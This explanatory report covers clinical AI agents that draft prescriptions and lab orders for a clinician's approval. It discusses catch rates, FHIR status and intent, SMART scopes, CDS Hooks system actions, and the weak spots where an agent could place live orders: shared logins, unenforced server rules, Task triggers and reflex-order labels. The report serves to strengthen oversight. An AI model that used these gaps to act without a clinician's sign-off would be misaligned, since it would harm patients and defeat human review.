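# Letting Clinical AI Agents Draft but Not Act: How Well the Approval Step Protects Patients

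## What it means for an AI to draft but not act

Many AI systems used in hospitals, clinics and insurance companies can draft a prescription, a reply to a patient or a decision on a claim, but a person has to approve the draft before it takes effect. Approval is required because the AI will sometimes be wrong, and a qualified person is expected to catch its mistakes before they reach a patient.

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years. Her prescription has run out, and the pharmacy asks her clinic to renew it. Unlike a refill, a renewal generally needs a licensed prescriber's authorization, as Tanner explains in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), and pharmacists typically cannot give it.

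An AI system could respond to the request by advising the doctor to renew the prescription and showing her the latest readings, leaving her to write the order. Or it could prepare the order, with the drug, dose and quantity filled in, and leave it in her queue, where one click signs it and sends it to the pharmacy. Or it could send the order without her, and she would find out afterwards, if at all. The tablet, dose and reasoning might be identical in all three cases, and only the power to issue the prescription would differ.

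Pharmacy Times, in *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026), describes a routine renewal as a clinical checkpoint, because the patient's kidneys may have weakened since the last one or another doctor may have added a drug. Fournier, Lapeyre-Mestre and colleagues (2012), in *Laboratory Monitoring of Patients Treated with Antihypertensive Drugs*, warn that anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can lead to kidney failure and high potassium in people who take several of the usual blood-pressure drugs. If the woman bought ibuprofen for her knee last month, her record may not show it.

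### Terms

An AI agent here is a language-model system that plans steps and uses software tools, for example to read or write to a patient record. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), a post for the trade association of record-system makers, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes, stops or hands the task to a person. In the post's example of a colonoscopy referral, a writing assistant might draft the scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, contact her, offer her times, book one and trigger the preparation instructions.

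Much of this work passes through the electronic health record (EHR), the software a clinic or hospital uses to keep patient records and enter orders, notes and messages. A draft is an order, message, note or decision that has no effect until someone releases it. Executing a draft means making it take effect, for example by signing the order, sending the message or issuing the denial. In the approval step, a person must accept, change or reject the draft before it can be executed. Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical AI agents, classifies human oversight as a safeguard of the deployment, not a capability of the agent. One hospital can therefore require approval for a model's drafts while another runs the same model without an approval step.

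Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Rubber-stamping means approving so quickly or so uniformly that the approval no longer works as a check. The two often occur together, but a doctor who distrusts the software may still rubber-stamp because she has 140 requests to clear before lunch.

In a draft bill of November 2026 that is not law, Utah officials tried to define where review ends and rubber-stamping begins. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches her, with the authority to change or reject it. The definition excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete,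 and letting the output go ahead unless the clinician steps in. It also excludes review by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a judgment on the case at hand, which is the only one of these exclusions based on the reviewer's working conditions.

### Five levels and two boundaries

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sort clinical AI into five levels. They assign a level mainly by asking who has the authority to execute and whether a person authorizes each case. Applied to the renewal, the levels come out roughly like this:

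| Level | Name in Liu and Liu | The blood-pressure renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software shows the latest readings and kidney tests |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends renewing; the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order; nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor signs |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software sends renewals alone, for listed drugs and under set conditions |
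| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the blood pressure over months and changes doses as readings come in |

Drafting without acting is level A2, which has a boundary on each side. The action-enablement boundary separates it from A1. Once a system crosses that boundary, an order is ready to go, so Liu and Liu require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before its release. A signature alone may not meet this standard. A doctor who signs forty renewals with one click has authorized them explicitly, but hardly case by case. Signing a single renewal without the kidney tests in view is case-specific but not informed.

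The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software may act without anyone authorizing each case at the time, although people still write the rules in advance and may audit the results later. A renewal pilot in Utah is moving toward this boundary, but Tanner reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in early November 2026.

A level applies to a specific task and action within a workflow, not to a product as a whole. The same agent might be at A2 for the renewal order and at A3 for the text message asking the patient to come in for a blood test. A vendor's promise of human approval is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which of the product's actions the human sees.

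*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels. The highest is an agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, which is close to the middle of Liu and Liu's scale. Liu and Liu do not argue that every system should move up their scale. They write that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, and that their worked classifications do not establish that delegated action is safe. The scale provides a vocabulary for describing systems, but whether independent raters would place the same system at the same level has yet to be tested.

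### Two claims inside one

Anyone who calls an A2 system safe because a person approves every order is claiming both that the software cannot execute orders on its own and that the reviewer catches the errors. These claims need quite different evidence.

An engineer can check the claim about the software by inspecting the agent's permissions and trying to make it sign something. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend building limits into the agent's tools, so that a tool rejects a forbidden call whatever the model attempts. A written instruction to the model gives weaker protection because the model may not follow it. Checking permissions, however thoroughly, does not test the claim about the reviewer. That requires observing how reviewers handle drafts that are wrong.

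The software may therefore prevent the agent from ever executing an order alone, even though the review catches no errors. If a doctor signs everything in her queue, every order in the log carries a human signature, but each wrong order still reaches the pharmacy, only later than it would at A3.

Something similar happened at the Mayo Clinic without AI. In *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025) studied renewal requests for blood-pressure drugs at practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The requests used to arrive without the patient's latest blood pressure, last visit or laboratory results. In 2022 the clinic added a panel under each request, with green ticks for monitoring that was up to date and red crosses for anything missing or overdue. Of 19,968 requests, 9,256 (46%) passed on every item, but clinicians approved 17,973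 (90%). Even if they approved every request that passed, they must also have approved at least 8,717 of the 10,712 that did not (81%).

This count does not measure errors, because an overdue potassium test does not make the tablet wrong, leaving a patient without her tablets has risks too, and a doctor may well have renewed the drug and ordered the test the same afternoon. Mayo had also told its clinicians that a red cross did not oblige them to deal with the missing item. Still, Matulis and colleagues suspect that time pressure led doctors to put speed ahead of detailed review, and blood-pressure control improved no more than at comparison clinics without the panel. The software could not renew a prescription alone in any of these cases, but a patient who knew only that could not have told whether anyone had reviewed the prescription before approving it.

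### Counting the errors that get through

A short formula keeps the two parties' contributions apart. Let N be the number of drafts, e the error rate (the share of drafts that contain an error) and d the catch rate (the share of those erroneous drafts that the approval step stops or corrects). Then:

errors released = N × e × (1 − d)

The approval step itself stops N × e × d errors.

Suppose a clinic's agent drafts 1,000 renewals, 4% of them are wrong (e), and the doctors reviewing them catch 70% of the wrong ones (d). The doctors stop 28 of the 40 wrong drafts, and 12 pass. The clinic then moves to a better model, and e falls to 1%. Because the doctors now find an error in about one draft in 100 instead of one in 25, they relax, and d falls to 10%. In another 1,000 drafts, 10 are wrong, and the doctors stop 1 and let 9 pass.

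Patients are slightly better off, with 9 errors getting through instead of 12. But the doctors now catch only 1 of the new model's 10 errors. If they had stayed as alert as before, only 3 would have passed. If they had stopped reading altogether, all 10 would have passed, which is still fewer than under the old model. A clinic that sees fewer mishaps after an upgrade therefore cannot conclude that its review works. A faster agent may also produce more drafts. At 2,000 drafts, the better model and the less alert doctors let 18 errors through, 50% more than before the upgrade.

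When an approval step rarely catches errors, one response is to remove it. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation that used an AI system to sort incoming documents and send them to the right department. The designers had considered requiring an expert to confirm every dispatch, but as the classifier became more accurate, they left that check out of the working system and sent only low-confidence items to a person. This seems sensible for misrouted documents, because the recipient will notice the mistake and pass them on, but a patient who receives the wrong prescription renewal may not notice.

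The catch rate is the chance that the reviewer stops a draft, given that the draft is wrong. A doctor's general competence is a poor guide to it, since she might judge 95 renewals in 100 correctly when working from scratch and yet stop few of the drafts that the AI got wrong. The catch rate can't be calculated from ordinary records either, because missed errors and correct drafts are both logged as approved. Researchers estimate it with planted errors, which they put into drafts to see whether reviewers catch them, as they have done with AI-written replies to patients.

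The formula also gives all errors equal weight and leaves out correct drafts that a hurried reviewer rejects or makes worse.

### What lowers the catch rate

Time is the obvious constraint. At thirty seconds each, 140 renewals take seventy minutes, and thirty seconds is not long enough to open the chart, find the last potassium result and think about it. Missing information makes the shortage worse because the reviewer has to look for what the draft does not show. The Mayo panel removed much of that searching and the approval rate was still 90%, so better information is probably not enough for a doctor who has no time to use it. Errors are also rare, and a reviewer who almost never sees one stops expecting them. Hospitals knew this problem from their drug alerts and double checks long before language models.

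Diligence does not help with errors that come from shared evidence. In the ibuprofen example, the agent reads the woman's medication list, finds no painkiller and drafts the renewal. The doctor reads the same list, finds no painkiller and signs. Even a careful doctor who doesn't defer to the agent can make this mistake, because both are relying on the same incomplete record. For errors of this kind, d is close to zero however long she looks, and somebody would have to ask the patient. If the doctor reads only the agent's summary of the chart, she also misses whatever the summary left out.

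This may matter more as models improve. A better model should stop making mistakes that are plain from the chart, such as a dose that contradicts last month's note. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be ones the chart cannot reveal, and the catch rate d would fall even if doctors stayed just as alert. This is an inference, not a measured result, but it suggests that a catch rate measured with one model may not apply to its successor.

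Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an agent that prepares only low-risk work governed by a protocol. It would link to its sources, to help with missing information, and deliberately slow the reviewer down at high-risk steps, to reduce haste. The proposal comes from an opinion piece and has not been tested in a trial, and neither feature would have revealed the ibuprofen.

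### Severity, undoing and delay

Nine released errors could mean nine patients with a slightly wrong tablet count, or eight such patients and one with failing kidneys. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades agents by how severe and direct the harm from a mistake would be, from administrative slips to immediate injury. In its tier for decision support, errors may have clinical consequences even when a clinician signs off. For a given workload, it therefore matters a good deal whether the few errors that reviewers catch are the dangerous ones, which a single catch rate does not show.

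Much also depends on whether the action can be undone. A draft is easy to discard. The clinic can cancel an order it has sent until the pharmacy hands over the tablets, but after the patient has swallowed them, it can only treat the effects. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approved it. A doctor's signature doesn't make a wrong prescription any easier to undo. The review article *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions and warns against a nominal review at the end.

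Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a separate article about robots and other physical devices, describes recovery from a failure as detecting it, interrupting it, reversing it or compensating for it clinically, and limiting its consequences. These terms also apply reasonably well to prescriptions. A clinic can stop a renewal at any time, but if nobody tests the patient, a slow rise in potassium goes undetected and nobody stops the renewal.

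The approval step also makes patients wait. Tanner notes that patients may struggle to see a clinician just to renew a drug, particularly where providers are scarce. Each draft that waits for a signature adds to the delay. Suppose every draft in the invented clinic waits one day. For every 1,000 patient-days of waiting, the approval step intercepts 28 errors under the old model but only one under the better model. Most of those patients will have a few tablets left and lose nothing by waiting, but some will have run out.

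The trade-off between careful review and fast treatment is harder in urgent cases. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a framework for deciding what doctors may delegate, counts time-critical consequences among the reasons to require more human review, alongside severe or irreversible harm. An urgent case leaves little time to correct a mistake, which is a fair reason to have a doctor review it, but waiting for that review is also most dangerous for the patient when the case is urgent.

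## How electronic health records hold an order until someone signs it

An order in an electronic health record can remain unsigned for days. Clinics relied on this long before AI agents, because nurses and assistants prepare many of the orders that doctors sign. An agent that drafts but does not act does the same preparation. Whether it could also put an order into effect on its own depends on how the record system separates permission to prepare orders from permission to sign them.

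An agent preparing to renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets might find that the patient's last potassium result is fourteen months old and suggest a new blood test. At this point, the doctor sees only a line of advice on her screen. If she accepts it, or if the clinic lets the agent create the order without asking her, the record system creates an order with the patient, the test and the reason filled in. Clinics often call this a pended order. The system has saved it and colleagues can see it, but the laboratory has not received it. The doctor can change it, delete it or sign it. When she signs, the system records her name and the time, marks the order as live and sends it to the laboratory. Someone then draws the blood, and the result comes back to the doctor's inbox.

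Record systems assign these rights by role. A medical assistant can typically pend an order but not sign it. A nurse may be able to sign some orders under a written protocol, such as an overdue potassium test for anyone on these tablets, but has to pend the rest. Doctors can sign orders, and so can nurse practitioners and physician assistants in much of the United States, though the details vary with state law and hospital policy. An administrator who sets up an agent has to give it one of these roles or create a new one. An agent with a medical assistant's rights is at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, while one with a nurse's rights is at A3 for every test on the protocol.

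Unlike a pended order, an order sent for countersignature takes effect before the doctor signs it. For example, when a doctor gives instructions by telephone, a nurse enters the order, the laboratory acts on it, and the doctor signs afterwards. If a hospital routes an agent's orders this way, the doctor sees a list of items awaiting her signature, much as she would with pended orders, but staff may already have drawn the patient's blood.

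### Status and intent

Vendors store orders in different ways but increasingly exchange them in a common format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards organisation HL7 publishes. FHIR represents a laboratory order as a ServiceRequest record and a prescription as a MedicationRequest record. Both have a status and an intent.

The status shows whether the request is in force. HL7's *RequestStatus* (2023) defines a draft as a request that exists but "is not yet complete or ready for action", and an active request as one that is ready for someone to act on. The intent shows how much authority the request carries. Under the definitions in HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023), a proposal is a suggestion that authorizes nothing, a plan expresses an intention but does not authorize others to act, and an order both demands the action and authorizes it. The potassium test could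 appear in the record in several forms:

| What the record holds | Intent | Status | May the laboratory act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's suggestion of a test | proposal | active | No |
| The unsigned order in the doctor's queue | order | draft | No |
| The signed order | order | active | Yes |
| A follow-up test that software adds after an abnormal result | reflex-order | active | Yes |

Software therefore has to check both labels on a request, its status and its intent. HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest*, in a ballot version of the standard's next release, describes an active ServiceRequest as an authorization to perform the service, but the same kind of record can also hold a proposal. A laboratory system that checked only for "active" could treat the agent's suggestion as a signed order.

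Some orders already become active without a signature of their own. For example, laboratories have long added a second thyroid test when the first comes back abnormal. HL7 calls this a reflex order and defines it as a supplement that takes its authority from a parent order and that order's initial results. An agent that labelled its potassium test a reflex order would be claiming the authority of a parent order that no doctor had signed.

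HL7's *Pattern Request* explains that a request's status describes its authorization and does not track whether anyone has carried it out. An order for a potassium test may stay active for weeks because the patient never turns up. HL7 also says a request's intent, such as "proposal" or "order", should not change once the record exists. To turn a proposal into an order, someone has to create a new record that refers back to the proposal.

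Designers can have the agent write either a draft order or a proposal. A draft order becomes live when the doctor's signature changes its status. HL7's own examples of unsigned prescriptions take this form, with the intent "order" and the status "draft". If the agent writes a proposal instead, the doctor's acceptance creates a separate order in her name. The proposal is probably the safer design, because a server can reject anything else from the agent, and an auditor can later compare what the agent suggested with what the doctor ordered. But it creates two records instead of one, and someone has to keep them consistent.

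Neither label locks an order by itself. HL7 states that FHIR imposes no business rules on changes to a request, so a generic server could let a program change the patient on a completed request. A program may also skip the draft stage, since HL7's *Order Initiation*, part of a draft guide to ordering, allows orders to be created as active. HL7 describes the requester as responsible for activating the request, but its general pattern allows the requester to be a device rather than a practitioner. HL7 leaves stricter rules to each server and expects most organisations to impose them.

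### Suggestions with a button and actions without one

CDS Hooks, another HL7 standard, lets an AI product from outside the record system show its suggestions to the doctor (CDS stands for clinical decision support). The record system calls the outside service at set moments in the doctor's work, known as hooks. HL7's *Order Sign* describes the hook that fires when a clinician is ready to sign. It passes on the full details of the unsigned orders, including dose and quantity, shortly before they leave draft status. Many hospitals also show drug warnings at this point, and doctors often override them.

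Under HL7's CDS Hooks standard (*2.0 Release*), services should answer in roughly half a second. A language-model agent that reads a whole chart may well need longer, so a developer may have it prepare its answer in advance. The patient's data can change in the meantime. HL7 lists dangerous suggestions and decisions based on outdated data among the standard's safety risks, and expects vendors and hospitals to vet each service before they connect it.

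The service's answer appears as cards on the doctor's screen. A card may carry a suggestion with a button, for example "Order potassium test". The button triggers one or more actions, each of which creates, updates or deletes something in the record. The record system may preselect a suggestion that the service recommends. HL7 specifies that selecting a suggestion selects all of its actions. The service must supply a readable description of each action, but the record system does not have to show it. A doctor who clicks the potassium button could therefore also delete an older order without having seen that this was part of the suggestion.

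CDS Hooks also has a route that bypasses the doctor, the system action, which HL7's *Change Log* lists among the additions in version 2.0. A system action has the same structure as an action behind a button, so its format allows it to create, update or delete an order, but it doesn't appear on any card. The outside service proposes it, and the record system decides whether to apply it without asking the user.

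The sensible uses of system actions are mostly clerical. A proposed addition to HL7's guidance on insurance coverage would make them the preferred way to write coverage information into the record without user intervention. System actions share a structure with suggested actions, which has caused some confusion. An unresolved change request at HL7 would add an explicit statement that the two are not interchangeable and that suggested actions are for changes a user should review. A hospital that connects an agent through CDS Hooks therefore has to find out whether its record system applies that agent's system actions, and to which kinds of records. The hospital could reasonably accept an insurance code on an existing order and refuse everything else.

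### Whether a permission can stop at drafts

Software that directly reads or writes the record normally presents an access token, a digital pass that lists what its holder may do. SMART on FHIR is the usual standard for these permissions, which it calls scopes. In version 1, a scope could allow reading, writing or both for a type of record. Version 2 scopes can allow creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching separately.

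This is finer-grained but still too coarse for the potassium test, because permission to create a ServiceRequest covers both drafts and active orders. An agent with plain "create" permission could place a live order in a single step by creating it as active.

Version 2 also lets an administrator attach a condition to a scope. HL7's *SMART App Launch* gives the example of permission to read only laboratory observations. The equivalent for the agent would be something like `user/ServiceRequest.cu?status=draft`, which would let it create and update orders on a user's behalf as long as they are drafts. Not every server will honour this. According to HL7, servers declare whether they support the detailed syntax, and the initial goal in the 2021 ballot text of version 2 was a small common core of conditions, including the record's category.

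At least one FHIR server, Aidbox, can apply the condition to writing. Health Samurai's *SMART*, the Aidbox documentation, describes conditions on create, update and delete permissions from version 2608 onward; earlier versions reject such scopes. A record that a program creates must meet the condition. When a program updates a record, both the stored version and the new version must meet it, so the program cannot move a record out of the permitted set. Health Samurai's examples do not involve draft orders, but by the same rule an agent limited to drafts could create and correct the potassium order, and the server would refuse any attempt to make it active or to alter a signed order.

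A server like Aidbox can therefore use scopes to limit an agent to drafts, with some exceptions. Aidbox does not accept conditions on system-level scopes, which are meant for software that works without a user. An agent that prepares renewals overnight, when nobody is logged in, would probably need system-level scopes. Aidbox also ignores scopes if the token lacks a particular version marker. It still accepts the token, and its separate access policies alone determine what the program may do. An administrator who wrote a careful scope but relied on an outside identity provider to issue the token could miss this. Access policies may be a better place to set the limit on drafts, since the server applies them to every request and denies access by default.

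Scopes limit an agent only when it connects by a route that uses them. If the agent clicks through the record system's ordinary screens in a session that a doctor has opened, the server attributes the agent's actions to the doctor.

### The rule for controlled drugs

Since 2010, a U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration rule (21 CFR Part 1311) has governed electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, which include opioids and many sedatives and stimulants. A prescriber's agent may enter the data for such a prescription, but only the registered prescriber may sign it. "Agent" here means a human helper, such as a nurse or a secretary.

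To sign, the prescriber has to identify herself with two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; a physical feature, such as a fingerprint; and a device separate from the computer she is using. She may not share the password or let anyone else use the device to sign. A helper can therefore prepare prescriptions but cannot release them. Granting someone the right to sign takes two people, so an administrator acting alone cannot give it to a colleague or to software.

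The rule also ties the signature to particular contents. The prescriber marks each prescription as ready to sign, and if anyone then alters its required details, she has to review it and mark it again. The prescriptions must stay on the screen while she authenticates, and the software may not transmit one she has not signed.

Section 1311.140 lets a prescriber sign several controlled prescriptions with one authentication if they are all for the same patient and she has marked each one as ready. A doctor with controlled prescriptions waiting for forty patients would have to authenticate at least forty times. She could sign forty blood-pressure renewals with one click only because the rule doesn't cover those drugs. It doesn't cover the potassium test either.

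For AI agents, the rule is a strong model for making software hold an order until someone signs it, but a weak one for making sure the reviewer considers the order. The agency wrote it largely to prevent forgery and the diversion of drugs to illegal use. Two-factor authentication is good evidence of who signed but poor evidence that the signer thought about the dose. Because each signature can cover only one patient, the reviewer must at least take a separate step for each patient, which ordinary renewal queues may not require.

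### What vendors allow

Some record systems don't let outside agents save even a draft order. *Authorization Scopes*, documentation from the American vendor Greenway Health, explains the format of write permissions but notes that the company's FHIR service does not currently support writing back to the record. An outside agent using that service could read the woman's potassium history and advise the doctor, but it could not leave a pended order.

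A developer ran into a similar limit at Oracle, another large vendor. In *Update ServiceRequest*, Hosey (2025) asked on Oracle's developer forum how to finish an app that opens when a clinician signs an order for a scan and checks the order against clinical guidelines. If another test would be better, Hosey wanted the clinician to be able to select it and have the app change the order. The developer console had no option to create or update orders, so Hosey asked whether Oracle could add one. This is one developer's experience from November 2025, not a statement of Oracle's policy, and Oracle may have changed the options since. It does illustrate a drawback of the strict approach, because the app could not put the better test into the order even with the clinician's agreement.

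*Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that Epic, whose record system many large American hospitals use, was exploring agents to help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays. Some patients at routine visits will need a test, and an agent's level on Liu and Liu's scale would depend on whether it pends the order or places it.

A hospital can't learn much about a vendor's own products from the permissions open to outside apps. An agent that the vendor builds into the record system can use internal functions that SMART scopes and CDS Hooks may not cover, so the hospital has to ask the vendor which of those functions run without a signature.

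Wider evidence suggests that agents mostly did not act without human approval in 2025. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December of that year. They concluded that systems sold as "agentic" worked under near-total human oversight, for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. Interviews can't establish whether the oversight was built into the software or was only a policy that an administrator could switch off. The findings are also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

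AI agents are limited to drafting orders even though they are able to place them. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite a 2026 study in *Nature* of an agent called MIRA, which ordered and interpreted tests in a sandboxed record system. The researchers called for validation and safety review before any real use. But an agent that can order a test in a simulation needs little more than the right permission to order one in a clinic.

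### Five conditions for the limit to hold

A hospital has to get five things right to let an agent prepare the potassium test without being able to order it. An ordinary mistake can cause any of them to fail.

The agent needs its own identity, without the right to sign. The common shortcut is to run it under the doctor's login, because that login already works everywhere. CDS Hooks gives only partial protection because it limits a service's access to what the current user may do, which is a tight limit for a receptionist but a very loose one for a doctor. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so people must supervise it through the record of those steps. But under a shared login, the log shows the doctor's name against everything the agent did, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them placed an order.

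The server has to enforce the rule that the agent can draft orders but not sign them. If a vendor only hides the "Sign" button from the agent or instructs the model never to sign, the server may still accept an active order from the agent's account. Everything looks correct until the agent, or a bug in the program around it, sends such an order. An engineer can check this in a few minutes by using the agent's credentials to submit an active order for a fictional patient in a test system and confirming that the server refuses it.

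The system must execute exactly the order the doctor approved. The two can easily differ when the approval screen shows the agent's summary instead of the order itself. For example, the doctor might approve "repeat potassium" when the stored order asks for a weekly test for six months. Updates carry a similar risk. In CDS Hooks, an action that updates an order contains the whole new version, not just the changed fields, so a small correction can introduce other changes. The remedy is to build the screen from the stored order and highlight every changed field.

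Any change to an order after approval has to cancel the approval. The most common mistake is to treat a later edit as clerical. For example, the laboratory rejects a test code, the agent replaces it, and the order stays active under the original signature, even though the new code may refer to a different test. The controlled-drug rule requires a new review of altered prescriptions, and the order-sign hook can fire again when a clinician re-signs a revised order. HL7's draft *Clinical Order Workflows* would let only the party that created a request modify it directly, while others send proposals. That would stop the laboratory from rewriting the doctor's order, but it might not stop the agent if the agent's software counts as the party that created it.

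A draft order must not trigger any action. If a laboratory connection responds to every new order without checking its status, it may print labels for an unsigned test. A scheduling system may also detect the draft and text the patient to come in. Under HL7's draft guide to ordering, an order becomes something to act on when it carries a special tag, when a message calls for action, or when a separate record called a Task requests that the order be fulfilled. An agent that cannot activate orders but can create Tasks might still get blood drawn if the laboratory's software follows the Task without checking the order. The agent's permissions therefore have to limit its use of these triggers as well as its ability to activate orders.

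A hospital also has to repeat its checks after software updates, because an update can change which parts of the record an agent can open even if the agent's permissions look the same. According to Health Samurai's documentation, version 2610 changed how its server determines which records a patient-level permission covers, so hospitals with customised rules had to adjust a setting.

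## Drug alerts and double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with how well people catch errors before treatment, mostly from drug-safety alerts and nurses' double checks.

### How often doctors override alerts

An alert appears while a doctor is ordering a drug that the software classes as risky for the patient, for example because it interacts with another drug or because the chart lists an allergy. In most systems the doctor can override the alert and go ahead with the order, often after picking a reason from a list. Here the software checks the doctor's work, the reverse of an approval step for AI drafts, but in both cases most of what the doctor sees needs no action, and she has to notice the few items that do.

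Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors later went through the charts and judged whether the overrides were justified. The share they considered appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100% and depended on the type of alert:

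| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

Doctors are usually right when they override allergy alerts, but much less consistently right when they override kidney alerts. The ranges are wide partly because hospitals switch on different alerts and reviewers use different criteria.

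In a more recent study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy, so most of the alerts were probably false alarms.

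Still, the override rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipate false alarms and select a meaningless reason, such as the default. This is alert fatigue, in which people who have seen many irrelevant warnings stop considering each one. The log could look much the same whether a doctor judged every alert correctly or dismissed them all unread.

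An override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors were right to override the alerts. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, doctors who want to override a "very severe" drug interaction alert have to type a reason and confirm it with their password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) found in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* that doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts over two years. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of them. About half of all the alerts concerned two blood thinners, and the usual explanation was that the doctor was switching the patient from one to the other. The software checked the seven days before and after each prescription, so it treated the switch as if the patient were taking both drugs together.

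Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found a very similar override rate, 87.3%, for the most dangerous interactions at an American academic health centre. But reviewers considered only one of those 193 overrides appropriate. In the study's wider sample, among patients who received the drug, an adverse drug event followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. The two teams used different criteria, so the contrast between the hospitals may be somewhat exaggerated. Even so, a hospital that knew only its override rate could not tell whether it resembled Leuven or the American centre. Likewise, a hospital could not tell from the approval rate of an AI agent's drafts whether those approvals were appropriate.

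It is also unclear how much the alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight comparative studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the fall in harmful interactions was small and could have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34, where 1 means no difference). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported more favourable results from 69 studies of a wider range of alerts, including dose and laboratory warnings. Nearly all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit to patients.

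Alerts can also prompt changes to prescriptions that posed little risk. In *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026) studied opioid alerts in five Australian hospitals. The alerts reduced the number of patients with a potential drug interaction, but not the number with an interaction that pharmacists considered clinically relevant.

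### A block that delayed treatment

Hospitals can change what doctors prescribe by making warnings harder to override. In a hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, compared with 54.2% for ordinary warnings and about 1% for reminders.

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near-absolute block on ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either this "nearly hard stop" or the hospitals' standard practice. Penn Medicine reported that the trial produced 342 alerts. The researchers counted an alert as successful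 if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) succeeded with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it.

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, some for as long as three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four came to harm, but Strom said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that the block "actually hurt people".

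If clinicians in the block group had responded as the others did, they would have reordered the drug after about 85 more of their alerts. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 risky orders but caused four dangerous delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which cannot be determined from the number of orders. An approval step for AI drafts can delay urgent orders in the same way.

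### When one nurse checks another

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by saying "I've drawn up three millilitres, can you check it?"

In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Trained observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the children's charts. The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the steps in detail. Nurses did independent checks on 36 of these doses (1.0%), primed checks on 3,296 (92.5%), and incomplete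 checks or none on 231 (6.5%).

The mandatory checks made no detectable difference to the error rate, which was 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are this high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. The comparison is imprecise because so few doses went unchecked, and double checks could have reduced the odds of an error by up to about a third. The study could not test independent checks because nurses hardly ever did them.

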